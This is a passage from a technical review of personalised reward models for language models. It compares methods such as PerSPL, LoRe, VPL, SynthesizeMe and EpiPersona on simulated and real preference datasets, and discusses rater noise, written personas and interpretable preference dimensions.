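Li and colleagues note that, without shared features, rankings of $2k-1$ or fewer responses cannot always identify $k$ types, a result they adapt from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016). Two types can therefore require rankings of at least four responses, and four types at least eight. This limit applies only to some populations, and *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) cites a proof that the ambiguous cases become vanishingly rare with longer rankings. For example, rankings of eight responses are enough for nearly all populations with up to six types. In a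 simulation by Li and colleagues, a method trained on pairs did no better than guessing which of three or four types had produced an answer, but longer rankings allowed it to recover the types.

Few people want to rank eight responses, so Li and colleagues lengthen short rankings by having a language model write extra responses and placing them all below the ones the person ranked. On two datasets, their full method assigned rankings to the right type 43.7% more accurately, on average, than simpler methods. A trained ranking model scored over 81% of the extra responses below the originals. But the person never judged the extra responses, so the longer ranking adds no information about that person's tastes beyond the assumption that they would have put those responses last.

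## How well do personal reward models predict real people?

Researchers usually test a personal reward model by setting aside some of a person's comparisons, fitting the model to the rest and counting how many of the held-out choices it predicts. Guessing would get 50% right. Researchers also test a pooled reward model on the same choices, and the difference between the two scores is the gain from personalisation. In published tests this gain is often large for simulated users but only a few percentage points for real people, and some personal models do worse than the pooled one.

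### Whose choices the tests use

Five datasets supply much of the evidence. The table shows how Xu and colleagues, the developers of PerSPL, used four of them and how Cai and colleagues used PRISM:

| Dataset | Who makes the choices | People | Comparisons per seen user | Comparisons per unseen user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Blends of ten reward models | 200 (simulated) | 45 | 9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Formulas applied to human ratings | 100 (simulated) | 50 | 10 |
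| Reddit TLDR | Paid workers comparing summaries | 40 | 100 or 150 | 50 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 38 | 25 | 12 |
| PRISM | Participants talking to chatbots | 1,287 | about 3 conversations | about 3 conversations |

Each simulated user in PersonalLLM scores responses with a weighted sum of shared reward models and always picks the one with the higher score. Many personal reward models assume that preferences have this weighted-sum form, so the dataset can only show whether a method works when its assumptions hold. HelpSteer2 is slightly more realistic because people rated its responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. However, researchers created the users by drawing random weights for these five ratings, and it is unknown whether any real person has the resulting preferences.

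The Reddit TLDR workers made about 3,750 comparisons each on average, which leaves plenty for testing, but they all did the same narrow task. Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) lets visitors judge answers to their own questions, but Xu and colleagues found only 38 users there with enough comparisons for their test, and these heavy users may not be typical. PRISM has by far the most people but the least data on each person.

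### The same methods on simulated and real users

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues compared PerSPL with seven other methods. Two of these were pooled models: an existing reward model used as it was, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on the seen users' comparisons. The only personal method not described earlier is group preference optimisation (GPO), in which a network takes in a person's earlier comparisons and predicts the next one. The table gives accuracy on unseen users in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs:

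| Method | PersonalLLM | HelpSteer2 | Reddit TLDR | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pooled model | 82.4 ± 1.4 | 67.4 ± 0.3 | 64.6 ± 0.8 | 76.9 ± 1.4 |
| Trained pooled model | 89.0 ± 3.8 | 63.2 ± 3.8 | 64.3 ± 3.8 | 78.1 ± 3.0 |
| PAL | 85.2 ± 1.5 | 56.9 ± 1.0 | 56.4 ± 1.2 | 58.4 ± 3.0 |
| VPL | 89.8 ± 1.2 | 59.6 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 1.3 | 61.9 ± 6.3 |
| GPO | 89.6 ± 6.8 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 2.7 | 77.7 ± 1.4 |
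| LoRe | 94.0 ± 0.9 | 70.1 ± 1.0 | 68.4 ± 0.4 | 78.4 ± 2.1 |
| Meta reward modelling | 92.0 ± 0.5 | 70.9 ± 0.4 | 69.8 ± 0.6 | 77.2 ± 1.6 |
| PerSPL | 95.5 ± 0.2 | 71.2 ± 0.8 | 70.1 ± 0.6 | 81.0 ± 2.4 |

PerSPL beat the trained pooled model by 6.5 points on PersonalLLM, 5.8 on Reddit TLDR and 2.9 on Chatbot Arena. Unlike the other models, it also learned from a large pool of unlabelled responses. The Reddit TLDR column is for 100 comparisons per seen user.

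The gain on PersonalLLM depends on how different the researchers made the users. In a version where nearly every user follows a single reward model, the pooled model's accuracy fell to 81.8% and PerSPL's only to 92.6%, so the gain rose to 10.8 points. A result like this shows that the method can find differences between people, but not how large those differences really are.

Much of the gain on Reddit TLDR probably comes from a weak baseline. The trained pooled model did slightly worse than the existing reward model on Reddit TLDR and 4 points worse on HelpSteer2, so the extra training seems to have gone badly. Cai and colleagues had earlier run the same Reddit TLDR test. Their results for LoRe and meta reward modelling, 68.6% and 69.6%, nearly match those in the table, but their pooled model scored 67.8%, 3.5 points higher than the table's. PerSPL's gain over that baseline would be 2.3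 points.

The low scores of VPL and PAL are also misleading, because Xu and colleagues ran these two methods on the small, old language models in their released code, GPT-2 and OPT-350M, while the other methods used features from a reward model with 8 billion parameters. In Cai and colleagues' test, where most methods used features from the same pretrained reward model, VPL scored 67.7% and PAL 65.9% on Reddit TLDR. These scores are about 10 points higher than those in the table, but no better than the pooled model's.

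On Chatbot Arena, four of the six personal methods did worse than the trained pooled model, and LoRe did about as well. PerSPL's advantage there comes from only 38 users, who supplied 571 test choices in total. A gain of 2.9 points on half of those choices is roughly eight more correct predictions per run. The five runs only reassigned the same 38 people to the seen and unseen groups. The existing pooled model, which trained on neither group, scored 80.3% on seen users and 76.9% on unseen ones purely because of who was in each group. PerSPL beat LoRe by 2.7 points on the same unseen users (95% interval 1.1 to 4.3), but the interval reflects variation between runs, not how the result might change with 38 other people.

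The evidence for personal reward models is weakest on PRISM. In Cai and colleagues' test, no personal method beat the pooled model by more than 1 point on unseen users, and PAL and LoRe did worse than it. With about three conversations per person, a model may not be able to learn much more than that someone is fairly typical.

Collecting more comparisons from each new person doesn't always improve accuracy much. When Xu and colleagues raised the number from 10 to 50 on a version of HelpSteer2 with more varied users, PerSPL's accuracy rose only from 65.5% to 66.0%.

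### How much there is to personalise

If everyone wants the same thing, even a perfect personal reward model can't beat a perfect pooled one. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call the possible gain the "room for personalization". It is the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of each person's own choices. They measured disagreement in three datasets before comparing eight methods on them:

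| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (simulated) | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit TLDR (real) | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

P-SOUPS assigns its users opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so they disagree almost completely by design. The PersonalLLM users here are eight separate reward models, and the Reddit TLDR users are the five workers who made the most comparisons.

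Personalisation helped more where users disagreed more, with the largest gains on P-SOUPS. Where users strongly disagreed, the accuracy of different methods varied by up to 36%. A separate reward model for each user performed well when there was plenty of data, but a model that learned shared and individual preferences together did up to 6% better. On Reddit TLDR, all the methods, including the pooled model, performed about equally, except for a language model that received three of the user's past choices in its prompt, which did little better than guessing. The five workers in this dataset made thousands of comparisons each, so a lack of data can't explain why personalisation added so little.

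Average accuracy can hide poor predictions for the people who most need a personal model. One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs. A separate model captured this user's preferences, the joint model captured them only partly, and the pooled model failed to capture them.

Dong and colleagues also tested adaptation to new PersonalLLM users. With 30 to 300 comparisons from each user, GPO came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on the full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the pooled model, so the simulated users did not simply fall into a few interchangeable types.

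### The cost to safety and reasoning

To look for side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' comparisons. They then tested it on RewardBench, where it had to score safe responses above harmful ones and correct reasoning above flawed reasoning. Training on Reddit TLDR users changed little. Training on P-SOUPS or PersonalLLM users made the model better at predicting those users but lowered its safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%, a loss the researchers call a "personalization tax".

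Their explanation is that optimising for individual preferences can damage a model's basic abilities. But they measured the loss against the model before the extra training, so some of it may be ordinary forgetting, which can happen when any model trains further on unrelated data. Methods that freeze the shared network and fit only a user vector would avoid this, but they could still give safety too little weight. The test also measured only how reward models rank existing responses, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained with those reward models would behave less safely.

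### Comparing answers of similar quality

A reward model can predict many of a person's choices by recognising the generally better answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tries to remove this shortcut. It uses 2,830 questions from different people, each with about five criteria based on what the person said they needed. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. A reward model passes if it gives a higher score to the answer that met the criteria.

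Human annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, the preferred answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 across three subject areas, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. Both scored high on general quality, though the preferred answers scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash itself, chose correctly 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject. When it also received the personal criteria, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalisation. However, the standard version of the test gives the models no information about the user, so the 76% shows how accurately a model can choose using a general sense of quality, not how well it can use information about a particular person.

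Personal needs often overlap with generally good advice. In one example, a person with a problem at work needed help communicating with their supervisor. The preferred answer suggested a structured conversation, while the rejected one discussed technical matters. A reward model could pick the preferred answer without any information about the person.

Writing style also helps predict the preferred answer. A simple classifier that counted only common words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that this is too low for style to explain the results, and paraphrasing every answer barely changed the reward models' accuracy. Still, several of the personal reward models they tested did no better than the classifier.

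Giving those personal models a person's past questions as well raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases, by up to 7.4 points, when the features came from an 8-billion-parameter language model. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry model without that history, using features from a smaller language model, scored 69% to 71%, higher than all of them. Each person appears only once in the benchmark, so it cannot test learning from someone's earlier comparisons. The preferences are also inferred from written criteria, and the people who asked the questions never chose between the answers.

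Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that did better on the benchmark produced better answers when used to train a policy or to select the best of 16 responses. The rank correlation between benchmark performance and answer quality was 0.37 for training and 0.26 for selection. Both were higher than the correlations for two earlier personal benchmarks, but with only six reward models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. The model that ranked last on the benchmark ranked second in both practical tests.

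### How often people repeat their own choices

No model can predict every choice of a person who sometimes changes their mind. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a rare retest with chatbot answers, in which ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs of answers to their own questions again. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

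A model's highest possible accuracy can be above the 68% rate at which people repeat their own choices, just as it was above the rate at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other. If people are equally inconsistent on every pair, a repeat rate of 68% means that they pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, and a model could be right that often. If they have firm views on some pairs and pick at random on the rest, the limit is 68%.

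For strong preferences, the same reasoning puts the best possible accuracy between 74% and 85%. The researchers' reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of these preferences among people it had not trained on. They describe this as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%, but the model's accuracy could be as much as 12 points below the best possible.

These limits are rough. With 75 repeated choices, the uncertainty is at least 10 points either way. The study also seems to count a move from a slight preference to "about the same" as a failure to repeat, so not all of the other 32% were reversals.

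How consistently people answer depends heavily on the task. In the kidney study described earlier, people repeated between 80% and 94% of their choices. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again with the order reversed. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and the two ratings never differed by more than one point. People probably find it easier to be consistent about how similar two answers are than about which one they would rather receive.

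### Noise, similar tastes or weak models?

A small gain from personalisation could mean that people's choices are noisy, that their tastes are similar, or that the models are poor. The evidence suggests all three contribute, to degrees that vary between datasets.

Noise hides some of what a model has learned. Suppose that a model correctly identifies someone's usual favourite in a fraction $t$ of pairs, and that the person picks that favourite 80% of the time. The measured accuracy is then

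$$0.8\,t + 0.2\,(1-t) = 0.2 + 0.6\,t$$

A model that correctly predicts 85% of someone's real preferences would score only 71%. Differences between models would also shrink to 60% of their true size, so a true gain of 5 points would appear as 3.

Noise also makes learning harder. Xu and colleagues reversed a fifth of the PersonalLLM users' training choices, which adds as much noise as if each user picked their usual favourite 80% of the time. PerSPL's accuracy was then 84.7%, compared with 95.6% in the main experiment, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways. If the test choices had been equally noisy, PerSPL would have scored about 71%. That is close to its actual score on Reddit TLDR, but this may be a coincidence, since nobody has established how consistent those workers were.

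The Reddit TLDR workers seem to have similar tastes. According to Dong and colleagues' figures, the five most active workers all agreed on 51% of pairs, split four to one on 22% and three to two on 27%. Two of them therefore agreed about 75% of the time on average. A majority vote among four of them, with ties broken at random, would predict the fifth's choice about 77% of the time.

This 77% is higher than the 70% that PerSPL achieved with 50 comparisons from each person. The two figures come from different groups of workers, so they are only roughly comparable. But the gap suggests that reward models still miss much of what people's preferences have in common, and that improving how they judge summaries in general could help more than improving personalisation.

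Agreement is similar in other datasets. *DMoERM* (2024) gives a typical range of 60% to 75%, and *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% for its own annotators. These figures are not much higher than the 68% of choices that people repeated in the retest, but the people and tasks were different. Separating noise from lasting disagreement requires both measurements on the same pairs.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which covers people's preferences about how robots should act, uses repeated judgments in this way. Participants judged 20 of its 1,800 scenarios again. The researchers used these repeats to separate personal taste from inconsistent or accidental answers, then gave more weight to participants who answered more consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a similar approach for reward models and would also check whether a rater's choices stay the same when the wording or order changes. Such weighting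 could reduce the influence of people who are undecided or find the task difficult.

Developers can also make raters more consistent by changing what they ask. *DMoERM* describes an experiment in which annotators scored texts on five qualities, such as readability and logic, before giving an overall preference. They agreed with one another more often than annotators who gave only an overall preference. This helps if the raters disagreed out of carelessness, but it may also hide real differences in taste by directing everyone's attention to the same qualities.

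### Asking people about answers made for them

The most direct test is to show people personalised answers and ask whether they prefer them. In the trial by Shenfeld and colleagues described earlier, volunteers chose the adapted answers 67% of the time after 15 comparisons each. In the same study's simulations, which used the same kind of learned features, an AI judge playing invented users chose the adapted answers 83% of the time after 10 comparisons and 85% after 20. The conditions differed, but the benefit was smaller for real people.

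*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a larger study that used a different kind of personalisation. It involved 87 people, who supplied real questions they had asked ChatGPT along with facts about their lives and tastes. A language model answered each question twice, once with relevant personal information and once without. The participants then chose between the answers without any instruction to favour the personal one:

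| Instruction to the language model | Preferred the personal answer | Preferred the other answer | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use personal information only if it clearly helps | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use it where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use it whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

More personalisation made the answers less popular. The results also depended on the language model. With the middle instruction, people more often preferred the personal answers from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordinary answers by 59.5% to 30.7%. The researchers chose questions where personal information made a large difference, so the percentages do not describe everyday use. They also tested the use of personal facts, not a reward learned from each person's comparisons. Such a reward might have revealed that someone disliked personal references.

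AI judges overestimated the appeal of the personal answers. When participants strongly preferred one answer in a pair, they chose the personal one 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging with the same personal information, chose it 67% of the time, and an existing reward model chose it 81% of the time. This casts doubt on experiments that use an AI judge in place of the user. Ma and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of pairs, but both had a written list of what the user wanted. The judges in the memory study had to infer this from facts about the person.

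The study's own reward model used the same weights for everyone. It scored pairs of answers on features such as length, headings and the relevance of the personal information. The features that counted most in favour of a personal answer were having more headings and being longer than the alternative. The model predicted 67.0% of strong preferences without the features about personal information and 72.8% with them.

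## Can written descriptions make up for missing comparisons?

A person's preferences can be described in words, such as "wants short answers, dislikes bullet points, likes to see sources", and a language model can judge responses by that description. The person can understand it, unlike a user vector, which is a list of numbers that means nothing to them. They can write the description themselves, or a language model can write it after seeing a few of their comparisons.

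Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, suggested that people could give feedback in ordinary sentences, and that a reward model could also represent what it has learned in language. They expected such a model to generalise better, in ways people could predict, and to be easier to inspect. But they warned that a reward model's internal representations may not match short phrases by default, and that training it to produce such phrases could yield rationalisations, meaning plausible reasons that aren't the real ones.

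### Why words might need less data

Two responses differ in thousands of ways, and a single choice doesn't show which differences mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, not a name early in the alphabet. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to thousands of numbers lacks this common sense, so it attributes the choice to every number on which the two options differ.

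A pretrained language model has learned from a lot of text in which people explain their choices, and it usually gives sensible reasons when asked why someone chose an option. Ten answers can separate about 1,000 possible explanations at best, but if background knowledge narrows the list to 16, four answers can be enough. This works only if the true reason is among the 16, so it helps least with people who have unusual tastes. When Barreto and colleagues simulated users who cared about things like the number of vowels, language models given ten examples did no better than chance.

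### What people say and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that the two differ systematically in humans. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions and what is socially desirable, while choices also reflect the context and its trade-offs. For example, someone might sincerely ask a chatbot for blunt criticism and then keep choosing the gentler of two reviews.

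Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two sources directly. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI system that would choose for them. People could see their earlier choices while they wrote, and their pay depended partly on how well the system chose. They then made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict:

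| What the model received | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Two well-chosen earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions. The problem seems to be how people write, not language itself, since Claude's descriptions did about as well as the raw choices. Claude's descriptions were also longer, averaging 1,546 characters against 239 for people's instructions. These results support having a language model write the description, but putting the choices into words didn't improve the predictions. A standard economic formula for attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%. No comparable formula exists for preferences between chatbot answers.

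Instructions did worst for people whose choices are hard to sum up. For example, some people prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both chances by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice the preference shouldn't change. Instructions and choices worked about equally well for people who showed no such patterns. Each additional pattern was associated with a 4.1-point drop in accuracy when using instructions and a 2.6-point drop when using choices.

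People also often misjudged which source represented them better. Excluding ties, 56% handed their decisions to the more accurate source, which is not reliably better than chance. When models were given both sources and the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time, so the outcome depends on which model a developer uses.

### Personas written from a few comparisons

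*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a description, called a persona, from a person's comparisons, typically between 5 and 15. The model guesses which of two responses to a prompt the person chose and explains why. SynthesizeMe discards the explanation if the guess was wrong. It repeats this with ten random selections of the person's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts held-back comparisons. The model turns those explanations into a persona. Using the persona, SynthesizeMe then tests ten selections of past comparisons in the same way to find the ones that work best as examples. A language model judges new responses with the persona and these examples in its prompt.

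The checks are less reliable than they look when data are scarce, because a guess between two responses is right half the time even if the explanation is wrong. Suppose the method has held back three comparisons and all the explanations are worthless. Each set of explanations still has a one-in-eight chance of predicting all three comparisons correctly. If the ten attempts were independent, at least one would get a perfect score 74% of the time.

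Ryan and colleagues tested the method on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, who had made a median of 7 comparisons, and 723 PRISM participants, with a median of 22. They kept only questions that seemed open to personal taste and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed, which makes every method's accuracy low. The table shows the results in per cent for two sizes of Meta's Llama model:

| What the model used | Arena, 8 billion | Arena, 70 billion | PRISM, 8 billion | PRISM, 70 billion |
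|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Persona | 57.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Selected examples | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Persona and examples | 57.9 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| Training on pooled comparisons | 68.3 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 63.5 |

The larger model's gain came entirely from the examples, not the persona. The smaller model benefited somewhat from personas on Arena, especially when it wrote them using instructions the researchers had refined with the larger model. It then reached 59.2% with the persona alone and 61.6% with both the persona and the examples. The Arena figures are uncertain by about 4 points and the PRISM figures by just over 1, apart from those in the last row, which are less certain.

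The last row is an ordinary pooled reward model. It beat every prompt by at least 5 points without any information about who was choosing, because it was trained on tens of thousands of other comparisons from the same two sites. Adding personas to this model changed its accuracy by about a point at most, well within the uncertainty. The personas therefore made up for very few of the missing comparisons. In their favour, they need no training, and accuracy on Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each extra comparison from the user.

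The ranking model in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) receives only a written profile and no comparisons from the person. On three datasets, it matched VPL, which learned from each user's labelled comparisons. However, the evaluation measured how closely the chosen text overlapped with a reference text, not whether anyone preferred it.

### Does a persona describe this person or anyone?

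PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a chatbot. Ryan and colleagues used an AI judge to decide whether each participant's persona strongly matched their statement. The judge found a match for 56% of personas from the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 46% to 47% when the researchers paired personas with the statements of random other participants.

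A persona therefore fitted someone else nearly as often as it fitted the person it described. Many of the descriptions are true of almost anyone. Among the Arena personas, 93 mentioned a taste for analytical depth and 82 a taste for structured information, while only 8 mentioned humour. Such a description can help a weak model by giving it information about what people generally value, which may explain part of the smaller model's gain.

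A persona can also be a stereotype in the stricter sense of a guess about someone based on their group. When the larger model received PRISM participants' demographic details instead of their comparisons, its accuracy was 53.9%, slightly lower than with no information. Examples of the person's own choices raised it to 57.8%. These results favour learning from individuals, but they don't show that a persona written from comparisons is free of stereotypes. The model that writes the persona still has to fill in what a few choices don't reveal, and it does so using whatever usually appears together in its training text.

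### Turning personas back into numbers

A fixed persona may also be wrong when the subject changes, since somebody who wants brief answers at work may want long ones about a hobby. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate lasting traits from the circumstances of each conversation. A language model processes each of a person's comparisons and infers the trait behind it, but represents that trait as a vector instead of a sentence. The method then replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a shared codebook, a learned list of vectors that stand for common traits. One person's choices about work and another's about shopping can map to the same entry if both favour directness.

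The method then combines the person's entries with the current request. In one version, a language model writes a description of what this person would want in this conversation, and an AI judge uses that description. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, this version predicted 59.4% of unseen PRISM participants' choices, compared with 57.2% for SynthesizeMe and 56.3% for the judge alone. On Arena the figures were 66.1%, 64.9% and 64.4%, with an uncertainty of about 4 points. When Zhang and colleagues kept the traits as text throughout, accuracy was 57.5% on PRISM and 64.1% on Arena, so most of the gain came from the learned vectors.

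The advantage was clearest when a new request was unlike anything in the person's history. Accuracy fell by about 4 points in such cases, compared with 14 and 18 points for two methods based on written personas. However, only the final description is readable, so a person who objected to it could not fix it by correcting a sentence in the codebook.

A second version of EpiPersona scores responses directly. Its best result on PRISM was 60.2%, against 56.6% for a Bradley-Terry model without personalisation. But Ryan and colleagues' pooled model, trained on more data, scored between 61.7% and 64.3%, apparently on the same test, since Zhang and colleagues report identical scores to theirs for VPL. As with other personal reward models, part of the apparent gain comes from a weak baseline.

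### Reasoning before scoring

In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model to work from a single sample of a person's writing. The model receives the sample and two candidate texts, writes an analysis of tone and phrasing, and scores how well each text matches the person's style.

The training pairs came from 63 writers of news articles, emails and essays. The better text in each pair was either another piece by the sample's author or the sample itself with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The worse text came from a different author or from a language model, which sometimes imitated the style of the sample's author. A large language model wrote analyses of these pairs, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. They first trained their own model to imitate these analyses, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward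 was 1 for scoring the right text higher, 0 for getting the order wrong and −1 for breaking the format.

The two stages raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new authors from about 76% to 78% to about 94%. Imitation alone raised it to between 86% and 88%. On kinds of writing absent from the training data, such as blogs and interviews, the final model scored 92.3%. Using three samples instead of one added at most half a percentage point. A general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters did as well with no special training, which supports the idea that pretraining supplies much of the knowledge needed to recognise a person's style.

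These figures look far better than anything on PRISM or Arena, but the task is different. The correct answer was whichever text matched the author's style, and no author chose between the texts. How someone writes may be a poor guide to what they want to read. For example, a person who writes terse emails may still want full explanations. The main test also involved only five authors.

Reinforcement learning produced some perceptive analyses. One author based an essay about sex discrimination on his own experience as a male secretary, and the model identified argument from personal experience as the defining feature of his style. Still, the training rewarded only the order of the scores, so an analysis that sounded right but had no effect on the scores would have received just as much reward.

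### Rewards built on named concepts

Another way to make a reward readable is to compute it from named concepts. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten, including correctness, verbosity, honesty and readability. One part of their network scores a response on each concept, another sets the concepts' weights according to the prompt, and the reward is the weighted sum. This is a reward-feature model in which people can read what each feature is meant to measure, except that the weights depend on the prompt rather than the user.

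The network learns the concepts from labels that show which of two responses is, for example, more readable. GPT-4o supplied these labels. Labelling every pair for all ten concepts is expensive, so the method requests only the labels estimated to be most informative. The network learned the concepts faster this way than with labels requested at random, but its predictions of overall preferences were about as accurate either way. The fixed list of ten concepts also can't represent tastes it leaves out, such as a taste for humour.

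### Finding and naming the directions of taste

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid writing the list by hand. Their method starts with a set of options, such as 100 films, and a network that turns each option's description into 4,096 numbers. It then finds directions in that space which correspond to reasons people might give:

1. It selects 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
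3. The model groups these reasons into themes and condenses the themes into ten dimensions, each with a name and a description of both ends. One end of "humour intensity" has hardly any comedy and the other has a lot.
4. The model compares options on each dimension, for example by judging which of two films is funnier. A Bradley-Terry fit turns these judgments into a score for every option.
5. A regression finds the direction in the 4,096-number space that best reproduces the scores.

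Each person then needs only ten weights instead of 4,096. Unlike the reward features described earlier, these dimensions come from the language model's knowledge rather than from other people's comparisons. The drawback is that they reflect what the model associates with people's choices, including any biases it has.

The method worked less well for chatbot responses than for films, wines or moral dilemmas. In those three areas, the named dimensions captured 15% to 17% of the variation between options, about half of what the best possible set of the same size could capture. For chatbot responses they captured 6%, about a seventh of the best possible. The chatbot dimensions also overlapped more, which is unsurprising for qualities as similar as "conciseness", "clarity" and "efficiency".

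### How a person's correction changes the model

After each choice, the system shows the person three statements about what the choice seems to reveal, such as "You like humour intensity" or "You aren't into action intensity". In one version, people keep or remove each statement, and in another they can move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". They don't write sentences of their own.

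The system averages this feedback into a set of weights $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ and rescales them to the same overall size as the weights fitted to the choices alone. It then finds the user vector $\mathbf{w}$ that minimises

$$-\sum_t \log\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_t) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}-\bar{\mathbf{w}}\rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{d}_t$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected options on the named dimensions in choice $t$. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, the second penalises large weights, and the third pulls the weights towards the person's feedback. The number $\mu$ sets how much the feedback counts against the choices.

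Suppose someone picks a film that scores one unit higher than the alternative for both humour and action. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 and no feedback, both weights are 1.06, because we can't tell from the choice which quality mattered. The person then keeps the statement about humour and removes the one about action. With $\mu$ at 1, the weight on humour rises to 1.51 and the weight on action falls to 0.15. A second comparison could also have separated the two qualities, but only if one film scored higher for humour and the other for action.

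### More accurate or merely more agreeable?

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and a third of each group did so without giving feedback. For that third, weights fitted on the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than weights fitted on ten random directions, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

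Random directions are easy to beat, so the researchers also tried the ten directions along which the options vary most, which a standard calculation finds without any language. The named dimensions did better than these for dilemmas but only about as well for films. For films, the gain may therefore come from having fewer unknowns, though the names still made the result readable without reducing accuracy.

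The other participants also gave feedback. The table compares the model that used their feedback with one that used the same named dimensions but only their choices. The first column of results uses settings the researchers tuned afterwards on other participants, and the second uses the settings used during the experiment. The last column shows how much people preferred the written summary of their tastes that included their feedback, on a six-point scale where positive numbers favour that summary.

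| Task and type of feedback | Accuracy, tuned settings (points) | Accuracy, original settings (points) | Preference for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five-step scale | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
| Films, five-step scale | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

Written feedback helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and helped less as the number of choices grew. This is the best evidence here that it can substitute for missing comparisons. But the gains are modest, and three of the four in the second column are either nearly zero or small enough to be due to chance. To get the larger gains, a developer would need to run a pilot study to tune the settings for each new subject.

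For films, people who kept or removed statements clearly preferred the resulting summary and rated its predictions more highly, but it predicted their choices no better. They may have liked the summary because it repeated what they had just told the system, or the statements may have captured real tastes that 20 film choices didn't test. The study in which people defended responses they had rejected gives some reason to favour the first explanation, because it shows that people readily accept reasons for choices they never made.

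### Does the description drive the score?

Even an accurate description can mislead a reader if the score depends on something else. In SynthesizeMe, the prompt contains both a persona and examples, and the larger model predicted at least as well without the persona. A user who edited the persona might therefore change the predictions very little.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) shows the same problem in a pooled reward model. It adds four named measurements to an ordinary text-based reward: the response's length, whether it refuses the request, how toxic it is, and how closely it matches the prompt. The area under the ROC curve rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But the reward is a sum of the four measurements, the original text score and terms that combine the two, so someone who reads the weights on the four measurements sees only part of what determines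 the result.

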